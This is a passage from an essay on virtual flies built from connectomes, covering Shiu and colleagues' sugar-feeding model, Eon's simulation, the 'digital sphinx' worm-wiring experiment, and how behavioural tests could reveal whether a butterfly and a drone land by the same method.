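The model is still evidence that the fly's wiring explains part of how it feeds. It predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would stop a fly from extending its proboscis to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons always activated the neuron that raises the proboscis. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations.

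The model's predictions were wrong for a type of neuron that seems to communicate partly through neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out. This fits Cao's point that a connectome omits some of what neurons do. The model also has no learning, no hunger and no background activity, since its neurons are silent until something activates them. Eon's fly is therefore far from a functional duplicate of a real fly, so Chalmers's principle doesn't apply to it.

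Andregg said in his first announcement that nobody knows what the fly's experience is. He later told The Verge that his group thinks the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" because it can smell, see and taste. Taste is the best example, since activity in the taste neurons leads to feeding, but this shows only that the simulation responds to virtual sugar, as the drone responds to flowers. Sight is a poor example because the visual system hardly affects behaviour.

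Eon's simulation is also not an upload of any particular fly. The Verge notes that it combines data and models from several animals. Even if the simulation had experience, it would not continue the experience of an earlier fly.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

The neuroscientists Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) responded to claims like Eon's by building a deliberately absurd model. *The digital sphinx* connects the wiring of a nematode worm, *C. elegans*, to the simulated body of a fly. The worm has only 302 neurons and no legs, and moves by wiggling.

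The fly's body had 148 sensors, which measured the angles of its legs and body and how these were changing. Brunton and colleagues randomly assigned these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They left the worm's wiring unchanged and trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real walking flies.

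The virtual fly learned to walk very realistically, but Brunton and colleagues call the model "scientifically meaningless" because no real animal uses a worm's nervous system to control a fly's legs. They think the trained network did all the learning and that randomly connected neurons could have replaced the worm's.

In comments published with the paper, the reviewers agreed with the basic warning but thought the experiment needed more work. One pointed out that Brunton and colleagues had not tested their claim about random connections, and asked them to shuffle the worm's wiring or replace it with a random network. The criticism is fair because Shiu and colleagues had done a similar test on their own model. Without such a test, we know that a worm's wiring can be part of a system that walks like a fly, but not whether the wiring contributed anything to the walking.

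Two reviewers thought the trained network might have used a real rhythm from the worm's neurons to time the fly's steps, since a worm's wiggling and a fly's walking are both rhythmic. One suspected that this would be harder with other behaviour, such as navigating by sight. If so, the experiment would be less relevant to a butterfly choosing a flower, which depends on more than a steady rhythm.

The comparison with Eon is also imperfect. The company had released few details, so Brunton and colleagues had to choose their own task and training method. They trained a network to interpret the worm's signals, while Eon's team chose some of its connections by hand and used controllers that could already walk. But in both cases, something other than the simulated brain supplied the detailed leg movements, so realistic walking was poor evidence that the brain was working properly.

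### What behaviour can show

Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a third virtual fly, which walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained on recordings of real flies. Researchers can therefore make a simulated fly walk with a network trained only to imitate flies, with a worm's wiring and a trained network, or with a fly's wiring and ready-made controllers. We can't tell which of these a virtual fly uses just from the fact that it walks well.

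Behaviour can still be evidence of organisation if systems organised differently would probably have behaved differently. Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test meets this condition, because the right response to sugar was about 100 times more likely with the real connections than with shuffled ones. This is strong evidence for the real wiring over random wiring. It is much weaker evidence about whether a carefully designed network could do the same, and engineers are good at designing such networks.

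A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was useless if they hadn't known it from the start. They could have tested it on behaviors it had not learned to imitate, such as walking with an injured leg. They could also have silenced individual neurons and compared the effects with those in a real animal. Carboncopies would go further and require a simulated brain to show the same internal patterns as a living one, including when the animal isn't performing a task.

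The same approach could show whether a butterfly and a drone land in the same way. Experimenters could project an image of a flower and control how fast it grows. This would be a better test than comparing two smooth landings, because a drone with a distance sensor can land smoothly too. If the image suddenly grew faster, an animal or machine that relied on divergence should brake, even though its height and speed had not changed. A drone that relied on a distance sensor would not respond to the image. If the butterfly and the drone both braked, that would be good evidence that they shared a method.

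Even if the swallowtail lands by the same rule as De Croon's drone, the two would share only a method of landing. The drone can follow that rule without hunger, a mate to find or any of the swallowtail's other concerns, and most people would not think that following a landing rule is enough for experience. To infer that the drone has experience because the butterfly does, we would need to show that the drone shares whatever gives the butterfly its experience, and we can't learn what that is from the butterfly's flight to the flower.
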